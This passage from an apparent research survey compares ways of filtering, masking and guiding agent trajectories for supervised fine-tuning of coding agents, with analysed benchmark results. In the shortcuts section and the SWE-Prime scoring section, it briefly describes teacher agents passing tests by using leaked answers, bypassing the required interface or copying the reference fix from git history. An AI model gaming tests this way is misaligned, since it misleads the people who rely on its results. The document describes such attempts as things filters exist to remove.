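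Several teams already train on failed attempts. Ludwig and colleagues include unresolved attempts in SWE-HERO's second-stage data, and *SWE-Trail* (2026) trains on 1,500 trajectories per condition regardless of outcome, but neither choice tests whether including failures helps.

A pass/fail filter often selects between tasks more than between attempts at the same task. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh et al., 2026) collected 4,286 attempts by the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1,415 issues. On 90.1% of the issues, every attempt had the same outcome, so the filter kept all or none of them. Where outcomes differed, a language model compared a passing attempt with a failing one and preferred the failing one as a training example in 28.3% of pairs. That figure reflects the language model's judgment and does not measure what a student model would learn.

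*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering trajectories by the agent's behaviour with filtering by outcome on a related task, in which agents fine-tune other language models. The behaviour filter gave a higher overall score (30.66, compared with 26.13), but the outcome filter improved results in 8 of 12 settings, compared with 7 for the behaviour filter. The ranking therefore depends on whether one compares overall scores or the number of settings improved.

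### Tasks of intermediate difficulty

Song and colleagues select tasks by difficulty, dropping those that their teachers always or never solve. Suppose a teacher attempts each of four tasks eight times.

| Task | Attempts that pass | Trajectories without the filter | Trajectories with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt error message | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Accept the space in "1h 30m" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
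| Fix a rounding error across three files | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair a fault that appears only under heavy load | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter changes only the first row. SWE-Master's training set excludes failed attempts, so a task that the teacher never solves contributes nothing even without the filter. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing tasks that the teacher always solves.

With the filter, the student scored 57.8%, compared with 54.2% for a student trained on a random sample of all successful trajectories. Both students used almost the same number of turns per task, 93.6 and 94.6. The 3.6-point gain is close to the largest difference that noise between two single runs could produce.

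The filter also changed the mix of sources. After all the filtering, which included some removals for length and format, about 66% of the successful trajectories from SWE-rebench remained, compared with 52% from SWE-Gym and only 13% from R2E-Gym, whose tasks are synthetic. No SWE-smith trajectories remained. Excluding SWE-smith, the share of successful trajectories that came from real issues rose from 47% to 80%. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on more real issues rather than from difficulty.

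Whether the filter keeps a task also depends on how many times the teacher attempts it, which ranged from 3 to 12. The filter drops a task if every attempt succeeds. For a task the teacher solves 90% of the time, the probability of this is 73% with three attempts but 28% with twelve. Filtering on few attempts therefore discards many tasks that are only fairly easy.

The gain that Raoof and colleagues got from tasks with long answers also favours harder tasks, although they measured difficulty differently.

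### Short trajectories and small patches

SFT trains the student to copy every response in a trajectory, which is a reason to select efficient ones. As *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues, a passing patch does not make up for redundant exploration or repeated actions earlier in the trajectory. However, careful work often needs more turns, so selecting for short trajectories can favour attempts that jump to a conclusion. An agent could fix `parse_duration` in fewer turns by not reproducing the error, but the student would then be trained on an edit with less evidence behind it.

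Shen and colleagues tested two filters while training student models for single repositories. One removes trajectories whose patch exceeds 40 lines, and the other removes those whose tool outputs average more than 600 tokens. Scores are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Repository | No filter | Patch limit | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231 tasks) | 49.9% ± 1.6 | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 50.1% ± 3.0 |
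| SymPy (75 tasks) | 46.7% ± 2.7 | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 44.9% ± 1.5 |
| Sphinx (44 tasks) | 32.3% ± 1.9 | 30.3% ± 7.0 | 37.1% ± 7.0 |

The patch limit seems to help on Django and SymPy but not on Sphinx, where using both limits together worked best. These gains are uncertain, at about 1.7 standard errors on Django, 2.5 on SymPy and 1.2 on Sphinx, where the 4.9-point gain is only two tasks. Picking the best filter for each repository from its own test scores also exaggerates the benefit. The clearest effect in the table is on SymPy, where adding the limit on tool outputs to the patch limit lowered the score by 6.2 points, nearly five standard errors.

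On general data from many repositories, neither limit had much effect on the score. The patch limit removed 28% of 7,400 trajectories and the tool-output limit removed 17%, yet all three students scored between 43.7% and 44.0%. The discarded trajectories seem to have neither helped nor hurt much. Shen and colleagues advise developers to work out filters for their own repositories.

A more elaborate measure, from *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tracks how the work unfolds. It combines seven quantities computed from the log of each attempt without a language model. The two with the most weight measure whether tool outputs become less varied as the search narrows, and whether each action matches the intention stated just before it. Others measure whether the agent works on fewer files as it goes, and whether it changes its approach after an error.

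One study scored 155,144 successful trajectories from CoderForge-Preview and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B separately on three sets of 1,024: the top-ranked, the bottom-ranked and a random selection. Trajectories averaged 34 steps in the top set, 41 in the random set and 53 in the bottom set, but the sets had similar numbers of tokens and the same mix of sources. The model trained on the top set did best on SWE-bench Verified. Its comparison with the random set is more useful, because 64% of the bottom set had serious faults such as repeated commands, compared with 14% of the random set.

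Such a score may also favour easy tasks. When Li, Liu and colleagues ranked successes and failures together, the share of attempts that passed rose from 54.1% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 86.9% in the highest. SWE-Master's filter, by contrast, removes the easiest tasks. A developer could use both by choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty and then taking the highest-scoring attempt at each.

### Attempts that use shortcuts

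Honesty filters remove attempts that pass without legitimately solving the task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one for command-line agents. It excludes attempts that use leaked answers or bypass the required interface, but keeps unsuccessful attempts that show useful diagnosis and error recovery.

SWE-Lego removed about 500 low-quality passing trajectories, which added 0.6 points, or three tasks. This comes closest to measuring an honesty filter's effect on the score. Even if the true gain were zero, a developer might still want the filter, because a student model can learn to cheat from its teacher, and a benchmark that doesn't block the cheating would count it as success.

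### SWE-Prime: a tenth of the trajectories

Zheng and colleagues combine several of these criteria in SWE-Prime. They report that students trained on a tenth of the successful trajectories beat students trained on all of them. They started with 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B at SWE-rebench issues, and 32,161 of those attempts passed.

The first stage gives each successful trajectory the average of five scores between 0 and 1:

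$$S_{\text{traj}} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(S_{\text{workflow}} + S_{\text{tool}} + S_{\text{redundancy}} + S_{\text{git}} + S_{\text{result}}\right)$$

The workflow score is 1 if the agent inspects the repository before its first edit and runs a check after its last one. The tool score is the trajectory's percentile rank for successful tool calls. The redundancy score falls to 0 if the agent makes the same call twice in a row, and the Git score falls to 0 if it finds the reference fix in the repository's history before editing. The result score compares the size of the patch with the reference:

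$$S_{\text{result}} = \min\left(\frac{F_{\text{gold}}}{F_{\text{model}}}, 1\right) \times \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{gold}}}{L_{\text{model}}}, 1\right)$$

F is the number of files changed and L is the number of lines changed. Suppose the maintainers fixed `parse_duration` by changing two lines in one file, while the teacher changed five lines across two files. The result score is 1/2 × 2/5, or 0.2. If the tool score is 0.8 and the other three scores are 1, the five scores average 0.8. Because the scores are averaged, a trajectory that copied the fix from the history could also reach 0.8, so the first stage discourages cheating but doesn't strictly rule it out.

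The pipeline then groups similar issues and takes the highest-scoring trajectories from each group. Without the grouping, a few common types of issue could fill the selection.

In the second stage, a language model divides each remaining trajectory into segments, which are runs of consecutive steps with a common purpose, such as tracing where the code uses a function. Long trajectories do not fit into the model's context, so it reads them in overlapping windows. The last segment of each window may be incomplete, so the model reconsiders it with the steps that follow. It then scores every segment from 0 to 10 for how much it contributes to the fix, how learnable it is from the information available at that point, and how risky it is. Segments that score below 7 stay in the context during training but do not count toward the loss.

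| Student and benchmark | Before training | All successes | Random 10% | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Verified | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 40.4% | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 44.8% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, Pro | 8.2% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 11.2% | 24.6% | 10.8% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
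| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro | 29.6% | 31.1% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 34.8% |

The first stage's selection beats a random tenth by 3.7 to 12.2 points, which is strong evidence that the stage picks better trajectories. But the random tenth did surprisingly badly. Training on it lowered the student's score in four of the six settings, whereas training on 1,000 random trajectories from DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the score of Kim and colleagues' student by 7.8 points. Zheng and colleagues report results for only one random selection, and an unlucky one would exaggerate the filter's advantage.

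The first stage alone beats the full set of successes in only two of six settings. It roughly matches the full set with a tenth of the data, which saves training time, and most of the further improvement comes from the second stage. Zheng and colleagues did not apply the second stage to all 32,161 trajectories, so it is unclear whether discarding 90% of them contributed to the final scores.

With both stages, GLM-4.7-Flash scores 10.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than with the full set, and the other five gains are between 2.1 and 3.7 points. The paper reports no repeated runs, and most of the smaller gains are within the range of noise. The gains are more credible together, because all six are positive and the students also needed 4 to 13 fewer turns per task. But the six results are not independent, because the students trained on the same selection and were tested on the same two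 sets of tasks.

Zheng and colleagues chose the settings by testing Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, so its result there is probably somewhat inflated. In those tests, keeping 10%, 20% or 30% of the trajectories gave practically the same results (50.2%, 49.6% and 49.2%). With 10% kept, masking segments that scored below 5 lowered the result from 50.2% to 46.8%, while masking those below 7 gave 53.2% and masking those below 8 gave 49.6%. If the lowest-rated segments were harmful, removing them from the loss should not have lowered the result by 3.4 points, so either the noise is several points or the segment scores are unreliable.

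### Sixteen filtering experiments on a 7B model

Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found much smaller effects with what appears to be the same collection, since the total number of trajectories and the number of successful ones match. Han fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in 16 ways on 500 to 2,000 trajectories using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

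Half of Han's quality score measures efficiency, based on how rarely the agent follows an error with a similar action and how few steps it takes compared with other attempts at the same task. The other half measures the variety of its actions and how often it uses names from earlier outputs. The experiments compare trajectories selected for the highest scores, for the lowest scores, at random, for success regardless of quality, and by only parts of the score.

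Han compared the 16 trained models by their SFT loss on held-out trajectories, where lower is better, because the resolve rate could not separate them. A model of this size solves about 1% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Han calculated that detecting a one-point improvement would take more than 3,000 tasks per model, but the benchmark has only 500. In addition, none of the trained models produced tool calls in the required format.

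This limitation comes from the amount and kind of training, not the model's size. Ludwig and colleagues reached 52.7% after training the same base model on more than 300,000 trajectories. Han's results apply to filtering small data sets early in learning.

| Training set | Loss on top-quality trajectories | Loss on random trajectories | Loss on low-quality trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.966 | 1.081 |
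| 500 random | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.523 |
| 500 successes | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.521 |
| 500 top-quality | 0.470 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| 1,000 random | 0.414 | 0.427 | 0.457 |
| 2,000 random | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.419 |
| 2,000 top-quality | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.427 |

Keeping only successful trajectories did not help; random selections from the whole collection, in which more than half of the attempts failed, did about as well. Between 500 and 1,000 trajectories, quantity mattered far more than quality. Doubling the data reduced the loss on top-quality trajectories by about 13%, while choosing the best 500 instead of a random 500 reduced it by 0.7%. Ranking by the error-retry measure alone worked as well as ranking by the full score.

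At 2,000 trajectories, the advantage of training on top-quality data grew to 3.6% on the top-quality test set and became statistically significant (p = .016). The two students were level on random trajectories, and the one trained on top-quality data did worse on low-quality trajectories. Han interprets the larger advantage as a sign that filtering becomes more useful with scale. Taken together, though, the results may mean that the filtered student became better only at predicting trajectories like those it was trained on, since Han used the same score to select its training data and the top-quality test set.

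It is also uncertain how well the loss predicts an agent's ability. Han compared the loss with the similarity between the model's first response and the teacher's. The two measures ranked four models in the same order, but four models are too few for even a perfect match to be statistically significant.

### A filter built from pairwise comparisons

Kim and colleagues avoid hand-written criteria and repeated training by using language models to refine their filter. The filter consists of fixed rules, a rubric that a language model applies, and a formula that combines the results into one score. One model judges which of two trajectories is the better training example. It compares each pair in both orders, and its choice counts only if it is the same both times. A second model reads the cases where the filter's ranking disagrees with the judge and proposes changes to the filter. The pipeline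 adopts a change only if it clearly improves agreement on a fixed set of pairs. The finished filter then scores every trajectory individually.

The search covered 45 candidate filters without training a student on the trajectories they selected. Judging filters by training a student on each selection used 3.5 times the resources for only three candidates. Kim and colleagues then used the finished filter to pick 1,000 trajectories from each of two pools and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them.

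| Training data | DeepSeek V4 Pro pool (4,286) | Nemotron v3 pool (17,220) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 53.9% ± 2.0 |
| Full pool | 63.1% ± 1.2 | 54.0% ± 1.6 |
| 1,000 random | 61.7% ± 1.6 | 52.9% ± 1.3 |
| 1,000 selected | 64.0% | 56.5% |

The filter beat random selection by 2.3 and 3.6 points. It beat training on the full DeepSeek pool by only 0.9 points, which is within the noise, but it used less than a quarter of the data. Training on the whole Nemotron pool did not improve this student, so only the selected part was worth training on.

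### When selection beats the full pool

Of these comparisons, the gap between SWE-Prime's selection and a random tenth most clearly exceeds run-to-run noise. SWE-Master's difficulty filter is borderline, and the effects of filtering by correctness are too small to distinguish from zero. Results against a full pool vary more but follow a pattern. The table orders results from Zheng and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues by how much the full pool improved the student.

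| Student and test or pool | Gain from the full pool | Further gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron pool | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, Pro | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek pool | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, Verified | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 13.4 | 2.3 |

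Selection helped more where training on the full pool had helped little. It added 2.5 to 10.0 points where the full pool had added at most 1.5, and 0.9 to 2.8 points where the full pool had already helped a lot. Noise would produce some of this pattern, because an unluckily low score for the full pool makes the gain from the full pool look smaller and the further gain from selection look larger, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 10 points.

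The pattern may also explain why the studies disagree. A student that still has much to learn from ordinary trajectories benefits mainly from more of them, as Han's did. One that gains little from the full pool may already have the basic skills, and poor examples could then hold it back. But the benefit of selection also varies by benchmark, since GLM-4.7-Flash gained 10.0 points on one and 2.3 on the other. Before building a filter, a developer can train once on the full pool and once on a random sample. If the full pool barely improves the student, better selection is more likely to help than recording more trajectories of the same kind.

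## Choosing which steps of a trajectory to imitate

A trajectory can pass every test and still contain failed commands, repeated searches and edits made by guesswork. Ordinary SFT gives these steps the same weight as the ones that led to the fix. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 passing attempts by eight models at SWE-bench Verified tasks with other passing attempts at the same tasks. Its scoring program rated 20.2% as well ordered and efficient, 69.1% as sound but imperfect, and 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, went in circles, worked in a confused order or never checked its fix. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

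These shares depend on the program's cutoffs, but a simpler count shows the same problem. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that 7.6% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's attempts that passed the tests on SWE-Gym tasks had hit the 100-turn limit without finishing.

Discarding every flawed trajectory would also lose the good steps in it. Developers can instead leave particular steps out of the loss, steer the teacher while it works, or cut off part of the trajectory.

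### Masking responses that cause tool errors

The SWE-Lego pipeline searches the environment's replies for error messages and gives the response that caused each error a weight of zero. In the notation used earlier, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\left(g_{k,j} \mid h_k,\, g_{k,<j}\right)$$

where m_k is 0 if the output g_k triggered a tool error and 1 otherwise. As described earlier, the failed response and the error message stay in the context.

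The pipeline doesn't mask errors from reproducing a bug or running test files, because these are often what the agent was looking for. (The introduction to *SWE-Lego* lists failing tests among the masked errors, but its method section exempts them.) Suppose a teacher's first six turns on the `parse_duration` issue go as follows.

| Turn | Teacher's response | Environment's reply | Counts in the loss |
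|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open lines 40 to 120 of the file | Error: the file has only 90 lines | No |
| 2 | Open lines 40 to 90 | The faulty pattern | Yes |
| 3 | Run a script with "1h 30m" | The error from the issue | Yes |
| 4 | Delete every space from the input | Edit accepted | Yes |
| 5 | Run the existing tests | The test for "1 0m" fails | Yes |
| 6 | Undo the edit and allow a space only after a unit | Edit accepted | Yes |

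The environment's replies still don't count toward the loss. The most serious mistake is in turn 4, but the editing tool reported no error there, so the student learns to copy it at full weight. Masking turns that produce tool errors removes clumsy tool use but not bad ideas. It also only keeps the student from imitating an error, whereas a negative advantage in RL would train the student away from it.

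The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes treating faulty segments the same way in the fine-tuning data for that open-weight model, so the technique is not limited to small research models.

### Masking and ordering in SWE-Lego

Tao and colleagues combined masking with curriculum learning, which orders the training data from easy to hard. They sorted trajectories by how many turns the teacher needed: up to 50 for easy, 50 to 70 for medium and 70 to 100 for hard. The student trains on the easy group first, then on easy and medium together, then on everything. They also tried ordering by difficulty estimates from a model trained on 1,500 human-labeled tasks. Ordering by turn count took fewer resources and scored about the same (half a point higher).

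| Training method | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Ordering only | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Masking only | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Both | 42.2% | 52.6% |

Masking adds between 2.0 and 3.0 points in the four comparisons, with an average of 2.4. Ordering adds between 0.4 and 1.6, with an average of 0.9. No single comparison reaches the 3.4-point difference needed to distinguish two individual runs, but the averages are more precise because each uses all eight scores. If every score is one run with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of each average is 1.2 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.85 points. The gain from masking is then 2.8 standard errors, and the gain from ordering is 1.1.

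Masking therefore probably helps, while the gain from ordering could easily be noise. All four comparisons favour ordering, but that would happen by chance one time in sixteen. Even if the gain is real, it might not come from the order itself. Easy trajectories appear in all three stages and hard ones only in the last, so the student may also see the easy ones more often.

Masking helped less in a second test. *From Patches to Trajectories* uses SWE-Lego's masking as a baseline with two student sizes and two teachers, and the masking added only 0.2 to 1.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. The gain may have been smaller because the training pool was much smaller, at roughly 630 trajectories. Masking adds about 1.5 points on average across all eight comparisons from the two papers.

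### Masks chosen by a language model

A language model can look for mistakes that produce no error message. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) used Claude 4 Sonnet to label each step of a trajectory as good, unnecessary or harmful by comparing it with the shortest correct path the model could find. Only the harmful steps were masked. The main aim was to use failed attempts, since manual analysis of 20 trajectories suggested that at most 24% of the steps in a failed attempt are mistakes.

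They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-smith trajectories and evaluated each student seven times.

| Training data | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% ± 1.1 |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, nothing masked | 28.5% ± 1.7 |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% ± 0.9 |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% ± 1.6 |

Adding unmasked failed trajectories lowered the score by 2.4 points, but masking their harmful steps raised it above what it was before the failures were added. By contrast, SWE-Lego's added failures did no visible harm, possibly because SWE-Lego kept only those in which the teacher had found the right files.

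The 1.3-point lead over training on successes alone is less certain, because repeated evaluation does not average out the variation between training runs. Three students trained on the same failed attempts with different seeds averaged 27.7%, 28.8% and 29.1%. In a more careful test, with five training runs on failures alone, masking raised the score by 1.1 points.

Masking steps in the successful trajectories as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, even though the model had marked only 4.1% of those steps as harmful. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, the model found 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. In a successful attempt, a step off the shortest path may have revealed the cause of the bug. SWE-Prime's segment scores, which also come from a language model, gave similarly erratic results when the cutoff changed.

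*ATLaS* (2025) goes further and leaves most steps out of the loss. A language model picks the steps that matter most to the outcome, up to a fixed share of the trajectory, and the student trains only on those.

### Learning to recover from errors

Masking an error instead of deleting it lets the student learn how to recover from it. If the pipeline masks turn 1 of the example, the student still learns to write the corrected request in turn 2 after seeing the file-length error. If the pipeline deleted turn 1, the student would never see the error that the request corrects. Since a student makes mistakes of its own, deletion could worsen covariate shift.

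*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) tests this directly, though on agents that write Python code to analyse satellite data rather than repair software. It compares three training sets, each with 100 trajectories per task for 12 tasks. One contains error-free trajectories that people had checked. The other two contain the same successful teacher trajectories, including errors and recoveries, and differ only in whether the erroneous turns count in the loss.

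| Training data | 4B: accuracy | 4B: turns with errors | 8B: accuracy | 8B: turns with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| With errors, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| With errors, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Students trained on error-free trajectories made more errors per turn than the untrained models. Including errors and recoveries cut the error rate by 20 to 34 points compared with error-free training, and masking the errors so that students did not learn to imitate them cut it by a further 5 to 6. Seeing recoveries thus mattered more than not imitating errors, although the error-free set also differed in other ways. People had checked its code and a model had written the reasoning afterwards, so it may have been less varied or less natural than the teacher's own attempts.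 These differences do not affect the comparison of masked with unmasked training.

Some pipelines nevertheless discard trajectories for tool errors. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), a multilingual collection of coding trajectories, excludes those in which the agent repeatedly misuses a tool. This filter may keep a trajectory with a single tool error, but it removes those with repeated errors even if the agent eventually succeeds.

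Other pipelines deliberately produce recoveries from mistakes. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a teacher watches a weaker agent and marks wrong actions as they happen. The training set keeps successful attempts that include the teacher's reflections and corrections, so it also covers mistakes that a strong teacher would rarely make by itself.

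### Using the known fix to guide the teacher

Masking can only remove steps from a finished trajectory. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes P2T, a method that changes the trajectory while the teacher is producing it. P2T draws on the reference patch, which most pipelines use only to check that a task is valid.

Simply showing the teacher the patch would not work. The teacher could go straight to the right line, and a student trained on the result would learn to make edits without evidence. P2T therefore uses the patch only indirectly:

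1. One model reads the patch and lists the facts and intermediate products that a developer would need before writing it, together with an action that would reveal or produce each one. A second model deletes entries that give the patch away. The pipeline arranges the rest in a graph that records which entries depend on which. The median graph has 18 entries.
2. The teacher, which sees only the issue, the repository and the trajectory so far, produces two alternative continuations of ten turns each.
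3. A curator model can replace one turn in each continuation to steer it towards an entry in the graph. It sees that entry but not the patch. The teacher then redoes the turns that follow.
4. The pipeline scores up to four candidates and picks the shortest one whose score reaches a minimum. If none does, it picks the highest-scoring one.
5. It adds the first half of the chosen continuation to the trajectory and repeats the process from there. Once the teacher submits a patch, the pipeline runs the tests and discards the trajectory if they fail.

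The score measures progress through the graph. Let U_t be the set of entries that the trajectory has established by turn t, and let A_{t−1} be those that were available beforehand, meaning that the trajectory had already established everything they depend on. The progress made in turn t is

$$\text{Prog}_t = \frac{|U_t \setminus U_{t-1}|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)}$$

unless the turn establishes an entry that was not yet available, in which case it is zero. A candidate's score is the sum over its turns, multiplied by a groundedness check that is either 0 or 1. The check applies to the turn that the curator wrote. That turn may mention only files and names that have already appeared, and a judge model must agree that its reasoning follows from what the agent has seen.

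One task comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A moto function ignored the filters that users passed. The correct fix changes one line, replacing a faulty call with a call to a helper that a neighbouring function already uses. Without guidance, the teacher began rewriting the backend and eventually broke an existing test.

At the point where the trajectory went wrong, the curator inserted a search showing how the neighbouring function reads its filters. This established one of four available entries, so progress was 0.25. The teacher then opened the helper without further prompting (one of five, or 0.20) and checked where else the library uses it (one of four, or 0.25). The total of 0.70 exceeded the minimum of about 0.5. Another candidate also scored 0.70, but the pipeline chose this one because it used 4,300 tokens rather than 5,400. The judge would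 have rejected the curator's turn if it had explained why the old call fails, because the agent had not yet seen the evidence.

### How much P2T adds

The experiments used about 1,800 SWE-Gym tasks and two teachers, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5. The students were Qwen2.5-Coder models, and each attempted every benchmark task once. In the table, "same number" means a random selection of P2T trajectories equal in number to those that passed the ordinary test filter.

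| Student and teacher | Test filter | Error masking | P2T, same number | P2T, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 40.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

The full method scores 7.2 to 10.8 points higher than the test filter and 7.0 to 10.2 points higher than error masking. These differences are far larger than noise could produce. In the first row, the average inference cost per task also fell by 15%, from $0.92 to $0.78, because the student's attempts used fewer tokens. Error masking did not reduce the cost.

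The control in *From Patches to Trajectories* (P2T) suggests that most of the gain comes from the additional trajectories, although the paper attributes it to the quality of each trajectory. With the same number of trajectories, P2T leads the test filter by 0.8 to 2.8 points, on average about a fifth of the total gain. Its lead over error masking in the same comparison averages only 1.2 points, well within the noise. Many of the additional trajectories are for tasks that the teacher, Qwen3-Coder, could not solve unaided. Under the test filter, about 70% of the tasks contributed nothing because Qwen3-Coder never produced a passing patch for them.

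Giving an unguided teacher more attempts did not bring its student up to the level of P2T's. Four passes over the tasks took about 272 GPU-hours, compared with 226 for P2T, but the teacher solved only 34.3% of the tasks at least once. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on the resulting trajectories scored 43.2%, compared with 50.4% for the student trained with P2T.

A simpler way to get successful trajectories on the hard tasks would be to give the teacher hints, then delete them from the trajectories before training the student. *RS-Claw-Evolution* does this with hints based on failed attempts and a reference solution, and its teacher's success rate on the 12 training tasks rose from 23.5% to 69.3%. The P2T experiments include no student trained this way, so it is unclear how much of P2T's gain requires choosing among continuations every few turns.

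Without the groundedness check, the student's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, and the 14-billion-parameter student's score fell by 8.2 points, which suggests that careless guidance would harm training. Choosing at random among equally good continuations, instead of taking the shortest, lowered the score by only 1.6 points, which could be noise, but made the trajectories 12.5% longer in tokens. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also trains on short solution paths before applying RL.

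P2T does not aim for error-free demonstrations. The teacher still writes almost every turn, and the curated trajectories average 72.5 turns, so they can include ordinary mistakes and corrections. The method requires both a reference patch and a working test suite, so it can't use tasks like SERA's that have no tests.

### Cutting off the end of a long trajectory

Some trajectories are too long for the student's context window during training. In both SWE-smith and the strictly checked part of SERA's data, about a quarter of the trajectories exceed 32,000 tokens. The usual solution is to cut off the end of the trajectory so that the rest fits.

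How much of a trajectory is missing matters. Shen and colleagues define the truncation ratio as the share of steps that fit into the window. They trained Qwen3-32B on three sets of 3,000 first-run trajectories, with three seeds for each set.

| Trajectories | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Complete within 32K tokens | 40.6% ± 0.7 |
| Cut, with the highest truncation ratios | 43.0% ± 1.9 |
| Cut, chosen at random | 37.5% ± 0.5 |

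The 5.5-point gap between the two kinds of cut trajectory is nearly five standard errors. A 60-turn trajectory with a ratio of 0.95 loses only its last three turns. With a ratio of 0.5, it loses its second half, which may include the edit and the tests, so the student learns mostly how to search. The random selection also contains longer trajectories, probably from harder tasks, so the missing steps may not be the only reason for its lower score.

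Training on slightly truncated trajectories scored 2.4 points higher than training on complete ones, but with three seeds each, the difference is only about two standard errors. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer trajectories come from harder tasks and that the last steps mostly deal with submission. The student evidently still submitted its patches, although none of the truncated trajectories includes the final submission. The model could already submit patches before training, so it may have had little to learn from those steps. For their final models, Shen and colleagues added truncated trajectories in order of truncation ratio and stopped at 0.88.

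### Removing the reasoning text

Removing the teacher's reasoning hurt performance far more. Shen and colleagues trained one student on 4,200 complete second-run trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air and another on the same trajectories with only the tool calls left. The first scored 41.0% and the second 23.0%. The lower score is from a single run, but noise can't explain an 18-point gap. The untrained model scores 24.4% at the same context length, so training on tool calls alone did not improve it.

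In the `parse_duration` example above, the teacher's reasoning connects the error in turn 3 with the correct edit in turn 6. It contains both the cause of the error, which is that the pattern allows no space, and where to permit one. Without this text, the student has to predict the edit directly from the code and the error message. It also learns to act without reasoning first, so it loses the chance to work through a problem during the benchmark.

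The experiment changes both of these at once, so it does not show which matters more. To separate them, one could let the student write its own reasoning, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* does, or record a teacher that works without reasoning, so that its actions do not depend on text the student can't see. *Open-SWE-Traces* includes trajectories recorded with and without thinking, which would allow such a comparison.

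Reasoning is useful only if it is sound, since the student copies it as closely as it copies the actions. P2T's scores drop without the groundedness check, which shows that training on claims the agent has no evidence for hurts performance. Error masking would not catch such claims, because an unsupported explanation followed by a valid command produces no tool error.

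## Measured comparisons with reinforcement-learning pipelines

A direct test of imitation against RL would train two copies of the same base model, one on a teacher's trajectories and the other by RL, with the same scaffold, tasks and budget. None of the available studies does this. The most controlled ones add RL to an agent the same team had already trained by SFT, and compare its scores before and after. Studies of RL without a teacher also compare one model's scores before and after, but they don't include a copy trained on a teacher's trajectories. Comparisons between papers control for little besides the base model.

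### RL after SFT

Song and colleagues measured SWE-Master after each of its two training stages. RL raised the resolve rate from 57.8% to 61.4% for the 32-billion-parameter agent and from 27.6% to 33.4% for the 4-billion-parameter agent. Both stages used similar tasks and the same scaffold, and every agent had 150 turns and a 128K-token context on the benchmark.

Noise between two single runs can produce a difference of 3.4 points. The 3.6-point gain barely exceeds that, but the 5.8-point gain is clearly larger. The two gains average 4.7 points, almost four standard errors if each score is a single run with σ = 1.2, so RL very probably improved the scores. A second evaluation suggests a smaller gain at 32 billion parameters. Song and colleagues normally block the commands `git log` and `git show`, which can reveal the fix. With both commands available, the SFT agent scored 57.0% and the RL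 agent 58.4%, a difference of 1.4 points. Song and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the agents' lack of practice with these commands, but noise could also explain them.

The RL stage differed from SFT in maximum trajectory length as well as in training signal. The SFT data contained no trajectory longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, whereas RL rollouts could run to 150 turns and 108,000 tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on longer attempts, which longer teacher trajectories might also have provided.

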